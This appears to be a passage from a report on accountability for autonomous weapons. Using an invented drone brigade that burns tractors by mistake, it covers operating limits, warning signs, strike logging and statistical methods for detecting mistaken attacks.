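Suppose the invented brigade's drones are all of one type, which searches for armoured vehicles and destroys itself when it attacks one. After reading the test reports and the conditions in the legal review, the commander signs a single page. The figures on that page are invented for this example.

| Subject | Operating limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Tanks and other armoured vehicles; never people or unarmoured vehicles | These are the only targets in the tests and the legal review |
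| Place | Two marked areas near the front, at least two kilometres from any village | Few tractors work there |
| Time | Daylight; no flight longer than 40 minutes; another drone checks the area for civilians within the hour before launch | Nobody tested the software at night, and the check soon goes out of date |
| Weather | No fog, heavy rain or snow | Mistakes in the tests clustered in poor visibility |
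| Number | No more than five attacks in one area before somebody looks at the results | All the drones share any flaw in the software |
| Lost link | The drone stops hunting and flies to a fixed landing point | The commander has not approved attacks without supervision |
| Software | Version 4.2 only | The testers used version 4.2 |
| Operators | Only those who have trained on version 4.2 | They need to know its failure modes and how to stop it |

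Below the limits, the page gives the baseline error rate: five mistaken attacks in 500 tests, or 1 percent, which means about one every five days at the brigade's usual pace. It warns that the figure does not hold for farmland at harvest. The warning signs follow:

1. An attack harms a civilian or hits anything other than an authorised target.
2. A second mistaken attack hits the same kind of object or happens in the same district.
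3. A drone attacks outside its area or hours, ignores an order to stop, or attacks after losing its link.
4. A drone turns out to carry a different software version.
5. A flight that should have returned a log returns none.
6. An operator, another unit, a villager or a journalist reports that the drones are attacking the wrong things.
7. Conditions change in a way that the tests did not cover, such as an early harvest or a new kind of enemy decoy.

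Each of these requires a named officer to inquire and to tell the commander the same day, but none of them proves that anyone has committed a crime.

With this page, the brigade would probably not have burnt nine tractors. The farming district lies outside the marked areas, so the first flight there would have broken the limits. If the commander had approved the district by mistake, the attack on the first tractor would have triggered the first warning sign, and the attack on the second would have triggered the second. The second sign is deliberately not based on the overall error rate, because at 1 percent a commander would expect about three mistaken attacks in 280, and an officer watching only the total might have accepted the first three tractors as normal.

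The page is useful only if somebody checks what the drones hit. Otherwise, the brigade will learn about strikes on tractors only when a farmer survives and knows whom to call to complain.

The list also creates a legal risk for the commander who signs it. A commander who has written that a second burnt tractor is a warning will struggle to convince a court that two burnt tractors were not alarming enough to require inquiry. Some commanders may respond by writing vague lists, or none, so a higher headquarters should set a minimum list for every unit that uses the drone. Leaving tractors off the list would give a commander little protection, because a court applying the Čelebići test would ask whether the available information was alarming, and pictures of burning tractors are alarming even if no one listed them.

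## What the weapon must record and send back

Most of the warning signs on the invented brigade's page depend on records. The staff cannot notice that a drone attacked outside its area unless they have its position, or that it carried the wrong software unless they have the version number. IHL does not list what an autonomous weapon must record. The most detailed lists come from engineers, several of whom had civilian robots in mind, and from recent bills in the US Congress.

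### One attack in time order

The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of engineering practices, describes a black box for AI systems. It continuously records sensor data, the system's internal status, its decisions, the behaviour of both system and operator, and the effects, so that investigators can work out why an accident or a near miss happened. For one attack by the invented brigade, such a record might look like this:

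| Time | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Software version 4.2 | Did the testers use the same version? |
| 14:02:12 | Operator's launch command, with his name and the number of the order | Who launched the drone, and on whose authority? |
| Every second | Position and height | Did the drone stay inside its area and its hours? |
| Every second | Link status: connected | Could anybody have stopped it? |
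| 14:21:03 | Sensor input: video and heat image | What was there to see? |
| 14:21:04 | Candidate targets: three objects | What else was nearby, and what did the software pass over? |
| 14:21:05 | Classification: object 2, "armoured vehicle", confidence 0.94 | What did the software take the object for? |
| 14:21:06 | Rule: armoured vehicle, confidence above 0.90, inside marked area | Which operating limit allowed the attack, and had somebody set it too loosely? |
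| 14:21:07 to 14:21:19 | Operator commands: none | Did the operator try to intervene? |
| 14:50 | Outcome: burning tractor, seen by another drone | What did the attack hit, and did it hurt anyone? |

The outcome has to come from somewhere else, because this type of drone destroys itself when it attacks.

Investigators can use such a log more easily if each entry points to the entry that led to it. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives an example for a small camera drone, in which a reader can follow a command from the pilot's controller through the radio receiver to the engines. The example also includes the pilot's own thoughts, such as "I want to go left", which no technical system can log. Likewise, the brigade's log can show that the operator sent no stop command, but not why. He may have been looking at another screen, or trusted the label, or not cared,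 so somebody has to ask him, preferably the same day.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose linking each use of force to a named officer, the version of the orders in effect at the time and the data behind the decision. Software would hold the rules of engagement in a machine-checkable form, test each act against them beforehand, and record whether it allowed the act, refused it or referred it to a person. The basic record contains only a digest of the input, a short code computed from the data. Investigators could use the digest to check whether a picture had been altered, but they could not rebuild the picture from it, so the brigade would need to store the picture as well. The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

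### Why an accurate log can describe an unlawful attack

Every entry in the table except the last could look in order even though the drone burnt a tractor. The log records that the software classified the object as an "armoured vehicle" and that this result satisfied the rule. Whether the attack was lawful depends on what the object really was, what harm to civilians the planners could expect and what precautions they took. Even a correct label would not make the attack lawful, since a protected military ambulance can also be an armoured vehicle.

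A confidence score of 0.94 means a 94 percent chance of being right only if somebody has checked that, among objects with this score in similar surroundings, about 94 percent really were armoured. Like the error rate in a test report, a score that testers checked near the front may not be accurate over farmland at harvest.

The score does not explain the decision either. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out that with machine learning, investigators can see what went into the system and what came out, but not necessarily how the system got from one to the other. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says it is almost impossible to understand how such a system reaches a decision, though he was talking about software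 that plans strikes.

Engineers can learn a little more about the cause of a mistake if the brigade has kept both the picture and the exact software. They can paint out parts of the picture and run it through the software again. If the score drops sharply when they paint out the tractor's loading arm, the software had probably taken the arm for a gun barrel. This evidence is useful, but it takes time to get and the method may not work for every mistake.

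The original error may also have occurred long before the mission log begins at launch. An article in Responsible Statecraft describes what Laurie Blank of Emory University calls "temporal accountability collapse", in which people make the classification errors while training the software, years before anyone dies. The log's only link to the training is the software's version number, which helps only if the manufacturer has kept the training images for that version.

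### Fifty hours of video a day

If each of the brigade's 100 drones records 30 minutes of video a day at 5 megabits a second, each drone produces about 1.1 gigabytes and the brigade about 113 gigabytes, or 50 hours of footage. A year's video, roughly 41 terabytes, would fit on a few large hard disks. Watching all of it would take more than six people working eight-hour shifts every day, though watching samples or relying on automatic alerts would reduce the work.

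Getting the data back is harder. The table compares three methods. It assumes that a line of text is one kilobyte and a still picture is 200 kilobytes, and that all 80 drones that do not attack return.

| Method | Data per day | What the brigade gets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | 113 gigabytes | Everything the cameras saw while the link worked | Anything filmed while the link was down |
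| Summaries: a line of text per classification and a picture per attack | About 14 megabytes | The label, score and position of each object, and a view of each target | Anything the software did not recognise |
| Recovery after landing | 90 gigabytes | Full video from 80 drones | All 20 attacks |

Recovery is the wrong method to rely on for this type of drone because the brigade would get back 80 percent of its footage but nothing about the events it most needs to examine. Live video would avoid that problem, but 100 drones flying at once would need 500 megabits a second in total, and constant transmission helps an enemy find them.

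Summaries are small enough to send over a poor link, but the software that made the mistake also writes the summary. If the software failed to detect a child beside the road, the summary will not mention the child. A still picture of each target partly makes up for this, because a person can look at the whole scene.

Over a weak link of 100 kilobits a second, a line of text takes less than a tenth of a second to send, a 200-kilobyte picture takes 16 seconds and a 30-second video clip takes 25 minutes. In the invented attack, only 14 seconds pass between the classification and the impact, so the picture would not finish sending in time. A 50-kilobyte picture would take four seconds. The brigade should therefore have the drone send the text and a small picture before it dives, and collect the full video from the drones that land.

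Recording everything can also slow the weapon down. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) explains that heavy logging can slow a self-driving vehicle because it uses the same computing resources as everything else the machine does. The paper questions whether fast systems of this kind can guarantee a record of every detail of an anomaly, and calls for standards set in advance for what they must log. For the brigade, such a standard might let the drone reduce video quality when the processor is busy, but never drop the entries about an attack.

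### When nothing comes back

A jammed drone may still return its log later. In Blycha and colleagues' fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone keeps records while it is out of contact and sends them when the link returns, and its authority to act lapses at limits fixed before launch. But the log may be lost if the drone is destroyed. *Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009) suggests sending a parallel log from an aircraft to nearby control towers or flight centres. For a munition that explodes, a second drone flying at a safe distance could receive the log over a weak signal, although a jammer near the target might well block that signal too.

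If the weapon doesn't send back a record of what happened, the commander has to order a flight to inspect the site, as the Ukrainians reportedly did near Bakhmut. The flight shows only the result, and it can arrive too late, after people have carried away the wounded and towed the wreck.

In a swarm, a group of drones that share information and divide up the work, each drone's log can correctly show that it kept within a limit that the group exceeded. The invented brigade allows no more than five attacks in one area before somebody looks at the results. Suppose that four have taken place, and three drones then strike within the same second. Each drone's log shows four earlier attacks and its own as the fifth, but the total is now seven. Only someone who combines the logs will see this. If the drones' clocks differ by two seconds, the combined log may even show an attack before the message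 that caused it.

A ground station that receives every message between the drones would help an inquiry, as would a shared clock. Blycha and colleagues would also give each drone its own entry in a register, listed under the system that directs it, so that investigators can trace its acts to a commander after the drone is gone. The register wouldn't show how the drones influenced each other, and engineers might have to recreate the whole flight in a simulation to find out.

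Cyber weapons in closed networks are the worst case, because the commander cannot inspect the results from the air afterwards. Stuxnet produced false readings, so even the target's own instruments did not reliably show what the worm was doing. A commander can test a weapon on a copy of the network, but the copy will lack any features of the real network that nobody knew about. Outsiders may discover a fault, and Buchan and Tsagourias say that reports from cyber security companies and the press should alert a commander, though such reports may come long after the damage. They add that a commander who learns that a weapon in a closed network is likely to commit a crime, and who cannot reach it, may have to tell the enemy that the weapon is there. Few commanders would do this willingly, since it ends the operation and exposes the weapon.

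### What aviation does better

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites the flight data recorder, which captures several types of data every second, as a precedent for keeping traceable logs of AI systems. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) drafts an open standard for an equivalent recorder for robots. A common standard would make investigations easier and let manufacturers share designs. An army would benefit considerably, because one inquiry might have to combine logs from several manufacturers' drones.

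An airliner's recorder sits in a casing that can survive a crash. A casing that could survive the drone's own warhead would add weight and cost to a machine that armies want to be cheap. It might also land among the enemy, who could read an unencrypted log, as Ukrainian officials say they read the module in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would keep the enemy from reading the log but would not return it to the side that launched the drone.

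A brigade needs to keep its records much longer than a flight data recorder does. Flight recorders typically keep about the last 25 hours and overwrite the rest, which is enough when a crash stops the recording. But a civilian may not complain to the brigade for months, and the International Criminal Court gave its trial judgment on Bemba in 2016, for crimes from 2002 and 2003. The text entries for 10,000 classifications a day would fill less than four gigabytes a year, so there is no good reason to delete them. Old video is riskier to keep, because it could reveal tactics and equipment to an enemy who obtained it, but a year's worth fits on a few disks, so cost alone is a poor reason to delete it.

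*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof box that stores all sensor data, with its time and origin, and the drone's response. The box accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Including a digest of the previous entry in each new one can reveal alterations. If somebody changes a confidence score, for example, the digest of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the digests, so a higher headquarters should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. None of this helps if the sensor was wrong. It also doesn't help if somebody switched off the recorder, so a gap in the log is itself worth investigating.

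**Access.** Investigators from outside the airline normally read the recorder after a crash, but an army usually investigates itself. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators depend on a state's willingness to share its information, unless the UN Security Council has given them binding powers. They ask whether outsiders should have the same access to digital logs as the army's own investigators, and leave the answer to states. Outsiders may have only villagers' photographs and wreckage as evidence, which show much more about where a drone struck than about why. The army's own investigators may also fail to get the logs, and Bo and colleagues advise states to train their forces to retrieve and use them.

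### Logs that the manufacturer holds

A brigade may own a drone without being able to use all of its data. The logs might go to the manufacturer's servers, or be in a format that only the manufacturer's software can read. The company may also know more about the drone than any one customer, since it can compare faults from every army that flies it.

American lawmakers have tried to improve the military's position. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, according to the committee's June 2026 summary. The problem also affects much larger weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the December text of that year's defence bill, includes a section on the technical data the military needs to maintain the F-35 fighter. Such data describes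 how a machine works, and a right to it does not necessarily include a right to the record of what the machine did in a given operation. A brigade's supply contract should cover both, along with the tools to read them and a promise to report faults that other customers find.

If the manufacturer refuses, the staff can fly a drone without its warhead over tractors and see how often it mislabels them. They would learn something about the error rate, but little about what causes the errors and nothing about the attack that has already happened.

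### Proposals and practice in 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, has the most detailed recording rules. It would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are detailed enough for a later review of whether the attack complied with the rules. The records would also cover the commander designated as accountable. The bill calls for secure logging, protection against tampering, and a central repository for failures and unintended behaviour. The "decision logic" requirement is the weak part because an engineer can record the rule that allowed an attack, but the neural network that produced the label may have no logic that a reviewer could read.

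The bill would also require that a drone not select and attack new targets by itself after losing its link. This is stricter than a logging rule and would forbid much of what Ukraine reportedly tried near Bakhmut. The bill exempts mines and cyber weapons from both requirements, even though the conduct of cyber weapons is the hardest to reconstruct.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar but shorter set of rules into its defence bill on 10 June. The rules require records of target selection data and logic, and a repository that includes near misses. In the brigade, a near miss might be a drone that mistook a tractor for a tank and then lost sight of it behind some trees. Liang was unsure the rules would pass, and the House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom. The testing office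 that the Senate committee wanted to check these weapons also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would require the Pentagon to identify each person who authorises, supervises or ends a use of force by such a weapon. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with a source not generated solely by AI. That would give an inquiry a second record, independent of the weapon's software, but it is hard to see how anyone could verify a target that the weapon picks after launch.

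President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. In November, Blycha and colleagues could find no public evidence that it had done so. They also describe Australian policy, already in force, which requires a named officer to be accountable for each military use of AI, a traceable relationship between the system's inputs and outputs, and a document for every delegation of authority. The weapons in the two reported Ukrainian cases fell far short of this standard, since both operated without a link and sent back no log.

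### Whether a commander may use a weapon that cannot report

One argument for allowing a drone that sends back no data is that armies already fire shells and lay mines that send back none, and no rule of IHL expressly requires these weapons to do so. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions. A commander who has another drone check the area for civilians, keeps the flight short and limits the targets may have taken all of them. The drone is also safer if it does not transmit.

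Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that prevented states from tracing conduct back to people would probably be incompatible with IHL, and that states should not deploy it. Portugal has said that it must always be possible to trace the use of force to the human operating the machine. Britain has said that an autonomous system "would need" automatic recording "to legally operate". Buchan and Tsagourias list connectivity and real-time supervision among the measures commanders use to prevent crimes. Article 57 also requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which they cannot do if the drone cannot receive the order.

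A gunner cannot call back a shell either, which weakens the objection that a silent drone's attack cannot be cancelled. But a shell lands within minutes, roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a drone may search for 40 minutes and select a target nobody expected. A silent drone can sometimes still be traced, as the investigation in Zaporizhzhia showed.

A weapon that sends nothing back is therefore probably not unlawful for that reason alone, but the commander needs some other way to learn what it hit. The tests may be enough to defend the first launch. If nobody has inspected the strike sites by the tenth, the planners know no more about how the weapon performs in that district than they did at the start, and it is difficult to call that constant care. Where nobody will ever be able to inspect the sites, the commander would have to be confident before launch that the weapon could find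 nothing civilian to attack. That might be true of a stretch of open sea, but it is unlikely to be true of farmland at harvest.

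## Searching the data for mistaken attacks

Once the hypothetical brigade has its records, and photographs of most strike sites from a second drone, somebody has to search them for mistaken attacks. Two people can review the attacks as fast as they occur, but mistakes are so rare that even a week without one is compatible with an error rate of 2 percent, twice the rate the commander expected from the tests.

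### How long a clean record has to be

If a share p of attacks are mistaken, and one mistake does not make another more likely, the chance that n attacks include no mistake is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, that figure has to fall to 5 percent, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True error rate | Attacks to review | Days at 20 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 3 |
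| 3 percent | 99 | 5 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 150 |

Drug researchers reason in the same way when a trial turns up no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains their "rule of 3", which puts the upper limit on the risk, with 95 percent confidence, at 3 divided by the number of patients. So 300 attacks without a mistake suggest an error rate below about 1 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels of confidence. A commander who wanted 99 percent confidence in the same limit would need 459 attacks without a mistake, or 23 days. The rule also works for subgroups, for which there may be little evidence. If only 30 of the 300 attacks took place over farmland, the upper limit for farmland is still about 10 percent.

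The brigade can review every attack, so for attacks the formula only shows how long the staff must wait before a clean record means much. For the 10,000 daily classifications, it shows how many to read. Assume that ten of them are wrong. A clerk who checked 300 at random, at 30 seconds each, would spend two and a half hours and have only a 26 percent chance of coming across any of the ten. A 95 percent chance would take about 2,600 checks, or nearly 22 hours. (The formula gives 2,995 because it treats the supply of records as endless, and 2,600 is the figure for a batch of 10,000.)

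Random checks are therefore a poor way to find wrong labels on the day they occur. A small number are still worth doing, because they give the staff a fair estimate of how many labels are wrong. A hundred checks a day would take 50 minutes and add up to 3,000 in a month.

Filtering the day's labels for "armoured vehicle" finds far more mistakes. The mistake most likely to kill a farmer is labelling a tractor as an armoured vehicle. If the filter returns 300 labels, one person can check them all in two and a half hours, or at least those for which the brigade has pictures. The filter cannot find objects that the software never labelled.

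### Why most alerts are false

The staff could also use a detector, a program that goes through all the classifications and flags suspicious ones. It might flag an object that received different labels from two angles, for example. Assume that it catches 90 percent of the wrong labels and wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct ones. For one day, that means:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
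| Wrong labels | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct labels | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only nine of the 209 alerts, about 4 percent, flag actual mistakes. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take 35 hours, more than a day's work for four people. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about a thousand to one, so even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alerts than real ones.

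The staff could look at each alert for one minute and study only those that still seem odd. That would cut the work considerably, but reviewers who trust the software too much will dismiss some real mistakes. The staff could instead set the detector to flag less. If the stricter setting catches 60 percent of wrong labels and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of correct ones, it yields 26 alerts a day, six of which are real mistakes, and the review takes a little over four hours.

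The stricter setting misses four wrong labels a day instead of one, but it can still reveal recurring faults, which are mostly what the commander is looking for. The staff need to catch only a few of the wrong labels a fault causes to notice it. If the software starts to confuse tractors with tanks and makes ten such errors, a detector with a 60 percent chance of catching each will almost certainly catch several. But if the detector cannot recognize this kind of error, it will miss all ten at either setting.

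### Noticing that the error rate has risen

The brigade's page of warning signs already requires an inquiry after one mistaken attack. The brigade could also check whether mistakes have become more frequent than the tests predicted. A simple rule would be to count the mistakes in each block of 60 attacks, or three days, and sound an alarm at three or more.

If the true rate is still 1 percent, each block has about a 2 percent chance of setting off this alarm, or between two and three alarms a year. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, the chance is about 58 percent. That is decent for such a crude rule, but it can miss mistakes that cluster across two blocks. Two mistakes at the end of one block and two at the start of the next would not set off the alarm, even though all four came in quick succession.

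Hospitals that monitor surgeons use a better method, the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. The staff keep a running score and update it after every attack. In the version that *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* sets out, one chooses an acceptable rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate p₁, and then:

- for a mistaken attack, adds ln(p₁/p₀);
- for a correct attack, adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a small negative number;
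- resets the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

With p₀ at 1 percent and p₁ at 5 percent, a mistake adds 1.61 to the score and a correct attack subtracts 0.04. Suppose the brigade sounds the alarm at 3.7. The first burnt tractor raises the score from zero to 1.61. Fourteen correct attacks lower it to 1.03, and a second tractor raises it to 2.64. Ten more correct attacks lower it to 2.23, and the third tractor raises it to 3.84. The alarm sounds on the 27th attack, regardless of where a block would have ended.

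At that setting, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 130 days, roughly as often as the block rule. If the rate of mistaken attacks jumps to 5 percent, the chart takes about 81 attacks on average to detect the change, against 103 for the blocks. The brigade therefore learns of the change about a day sooner, which at that rate means one fewer mistaken attack. The gain is modest, but the chart requires only a spreadsheet.

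Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that pooling surgical results over time can delay the discovery of a change. They recommend a risk-adjusted CUSUM, a chart that allows for more deaths when a surgeon operates on sicker patients. In their simulations, it did much better than another popular chart. A brigade could likewise allow for more mistakes over farmland than at the front. But this would be dangerous if the staff then treated burnt tractors as normal for farmland, because the brigade does not have to fly over the harvest, whereas surgeons often have to operate on very sick patients.

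These charts can monitor a rare outcome if there are enough cases. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* used them to track births of babies with low Apgar scores, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, where the expected rate was 0.44 percent. There were 27 cases in the year, ten more than expected, and the charts signalled while the rate was high. The paper stresses that a signal shows only that the rate has changed, and that every investigation should begin by checking the data. The brigade would therefore first need to check that its three tractors were not the same tractor reported three times.

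Small samples make a rise in mistakes hard to detect. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with seven patients and a failure rate of 1.25 percent. The hospital would have no failures 92 percent of the time, and still none 84 percent of the time if the odds of failure doubled. A chart for a single drone, or for a district with one attack a week, would be nearly useless for the same reason.

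### Where the sums go wrong

All these calculations assume that mistakes are independent, which is probably untrue when weapons share software. Suppose 20 of 2,000 attacks over 100 days are mistakes, a rate of 1 percent. If all 20 happen on the day the harvest starts, a review of 15 days picked at random has a 15 percent chance of including that day, although the formula gives 95 percent.

Averaging also hides clusters of mistakes. At the overall error rate in the two weeks when the nine tractors burnt, a block of 60 attacks would set off the alarm only about 27 percent of the time. But if only 30 of the 280 attacks took place in the farming district, the error rate there was 30 percent. The staff should therefore sort the results by district, target type and software version, and look at the first few attacks in any new conditions before allowing more.

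Unlike the illnesses a surgeon treats, an enemy can also adapt deliberately. An enemy who works out which shapes the software mistakes for tanks can build decoys, or hide real tanks among farm machinery. A review of the last 299 attacks covers the last fortnight, and the enemy may have changed tactics since. Including older attacks makes the estimate more precise but also more out of date, and no formula determines how far back to go.

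Reviewers may also fail to recognise some mistaken attacks. If they recognise only half of them, the number of attacks they must review at a 1 percent error rate rises from 299 to 598, or 30 days. If smoke or a roof always hides a certain kind of mistake, reviewing more attacks will not reveal it.

The staff can measure part of this problem by planting known mistakes in the records and counting how many the reviewers, or the detector, find. If the reviewers found 18 of 20 planted mistakes, their true success rate could still be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Even so, a brigade that ran this test would know more than one that assumed its reviewers were good. The test can't measure how well the reviewers or the detector find kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of.

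### Objects the software has never met

Some detectors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data. Recognition software turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and similar objects usually get similar lists. A detector can measure how far a new list is from those of the training pictures and flag the picture if the distance is too great. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) instead measures how much the input would have to change before the software gave it a different label.

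Papers often report such a detector's errors as a "false-positive rate at 95 percent true-positive rate", but they define it differently. *Counterfactual Distance* uses it for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it correctly accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for software that learns by trial and error, uses it for the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95 percent of the anomalies. A useless detector scores about 95 percent on that measure.

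Under the first definition, the detector flags 5 percent of familiar inputs however good its score is. If a brigade has 10,000 classifications a day, nearly all familiar, that is about 500 false alerts, or 83 hours of review. A supplier could therefore quote an excellent score for a detector that the brigade could not use at that setting. The staff need to ask for both the share of mistakes caught and the share of normal records flagged, measured on pictures like their own.

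*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that software facing an unfamiliar object can either give it a familiar label or ignore it. On an armed drone, either error can kill people. The software might label an unfamiliar harvester as an armoured vehicle, or it might correctly identify a tank but overlook the people standing beside it. The standard benchmark for these detectors does not penalise ignored objects, so a detector with a good score may offer little protection against the second error.

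An unfamiliar object may still be identified correctly, as when a tank is under a new kind of camouflage. The software may also make mistakes about familiar objects. The brigade's tractors may be of an ordinary type that the training data included, and the software may place them close to armoured vehicles because of the loading arm. A detector that measures distance from the training data would not flag them.

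### AI tools that read the logs

Language models can read logs much faster than people can. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of 162 research records, covers the use of these models to spot anomalies, predict failures, trace causes and write summaries. Most of the measured results come from the logs of computer systems or of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. These results indicate what might go wrong when models read drone logs, but they don't measure it.

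In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 72.3 percent of cases and the exact step where things went wrong in 50.0 percent. It first filtered out irrelevant parts of the record, and this filtering improved all six methods the paper tried it on. That suggests a brigade should give such a tool the records of one attack at a time, along with the orders behind it, rather than a whole day's logs.

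*AgentTrace* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Its method, which follows the chain of causes through the log, ranked the true cause first in 94.9 percent of cases. The two papers used different test cases, so the gap does not show which method is better. The paper's breakdown of errors is more useful. A language model that read the whole record made 173 errors, and in 82 of them it picked the step where the failure became visible instead of the one that caused it. In the brigade, that would mean blaming the drone's final dive when the cause was an order to fly over farmland at harvest.

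Both tests start from a known failure, but a commander's staff first have to find out that a failure occurred. The log of an attack that burnt a tractor by mistake may look like the log of a successful attack. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) comes closer to that problem, with 275 records for testing whether a tool can classify and locate ten types of fault. It concludes that its results call for specialised detectors and for comparison with methods that do not use language models.

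Some published scores are little help to a commander. *LLMLogAnalyzer* (2025) tested a log-analysis chatbot partly by measuring how closely its answers resembled reference answers. One of the chatbot's better scores was 0.55 for understanding web-server logs, where 1 is a perfect match. A summary could share most of its words with the reference and still omit the one line that mentions a tractor.

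Newer models may do much better on all of these tests. But even a very capable model will repeat the drone's label if it summarises only text, because the text contains no evidence that the label is wrong. It would be better to have a separate model label the objects in the pictures without seeing the drone's labels. A person would then check the cases where the two labels differ. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, which the staff can test with planted pictures of tractors.

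### Evidence from outside the brigade

Everything so far depends on the brigade's own records. The US air war against Islamic State, in which people chose the targets, shows how much such records can miss. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) draws on more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. Khan, a journalist, had also investigated more than 100 of the sites on the ground. Where the military accepted that it had harmed civilians, *The New York Times* verified nearly twice as many casualties as the military had recorded.

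Assessors relied almost entirely on video that aircrews had taken to see whether a strike had damaged the enemy. The footage often lasted seconds or minutes, too short to show survivors leaving a collapsed building, and it could not show people indoors or under the covers of market stalls. Officials visited the site to investigate in only one of the records, and interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses directly in only one other. A brigade that photographs a burning vehicle from the air and writes "target destroyed" would repeat this mistake.

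The strike logs were unreliable too. In more than half of the claims it found not credible, the military's reason was that it had no record of a strike in the area. Yet one assessor wrote that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". The logged position of one strike in Mosul was more than eight kilometres from the target, on the other side of the city. In another case, an officer was about to dismiss a claim when he obtained the full footage, after repeated requests, and saw that the blast had hit civilians.

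A drone that logs its position every second should make such errors rarer, unless the enemy has faked the drone's satellite signal. Staff can still search in the wrong place. After a report that a strike had hit a funeral in Mosul, an officer checked only for strikes on the nearest cemetery, although Muslims there rarely hold funerals in cemeteries and a video showed the entrance of a house. If a farmer tells the invented brigade that a tractor burnt near the mill on Tuesday, the staff should check every flight within several kilometres of the mill and a couple of days of Tuesday, including flights that returned no log.

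Under a Pentagon instruction issued in December 2023, assessors must have had no direct part in the strike and must search widely enough to find every operation that might have caused the harm. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, describes how this worked in 2025. It found that three air strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians. Because the areas were contested, the assessors used intelligence, imagery and public sources instead of visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses.

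The strikes took place in April 2025, and the Pentagon first acknowledged the deaths in August 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counted 208 civilians killed in the whole campaign. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents reported by outside organisations, so its count of at least 150 may not cover the same strikes. Taking 16 months to confirm a warning is far too slow for a brigade that launches 100 drones a day.

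A military can correct its findings years after a strike. In 2025, information from civil society groups led US Africa Command to reopen its assessment of a 2018 strike in Somalia. The command re-examined the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and found that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it already knew about. But in the database of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the militaries responsible had not yet assessed 8,129 incidents, roughly three-quarters of the total.

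Reports from villagers and journalists are useful for finding mistakes, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common mistakes are. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that patients report voluntarily, and their guidance advises against using the number of such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. Where the telephone network is down or people fear the army, a lack of reports does not show that there were no mistakes. Some reports will also be false, and the enemy may invent some of them.

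A second source of reports helps the commander estimate how many mistaken attacks nobody has found. Suppose the staff find six in a month and villagers report five, with three on both lists. Together they have found eight. If the lists are independent, the best estimate of the true total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten, so about two were missed by both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. With numbers this small the estimate is very rough, and it is probably too low, because attacks that are easy for the staff to notice, such as one that starts a large fire in daylight, are also easy for villagers to notice.

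### What a reasonable search plan contains

For the invented brigade, a day's search might look like this:

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review every attack, using pictures and photographs of the site | 20 attacks, 30 minutes each | 10 |
| Look at the objects labelled "armoured vehicle" | About 300, 30 seconds each | 2.5 |
| Check other labels at random | 100, 30 seconds each | 0.8 |
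| Review alerts at the stricter setting | 26, ten minutes each | 4.3 |
| Collect and match reports from outside | One officer for half a shift | 4 |

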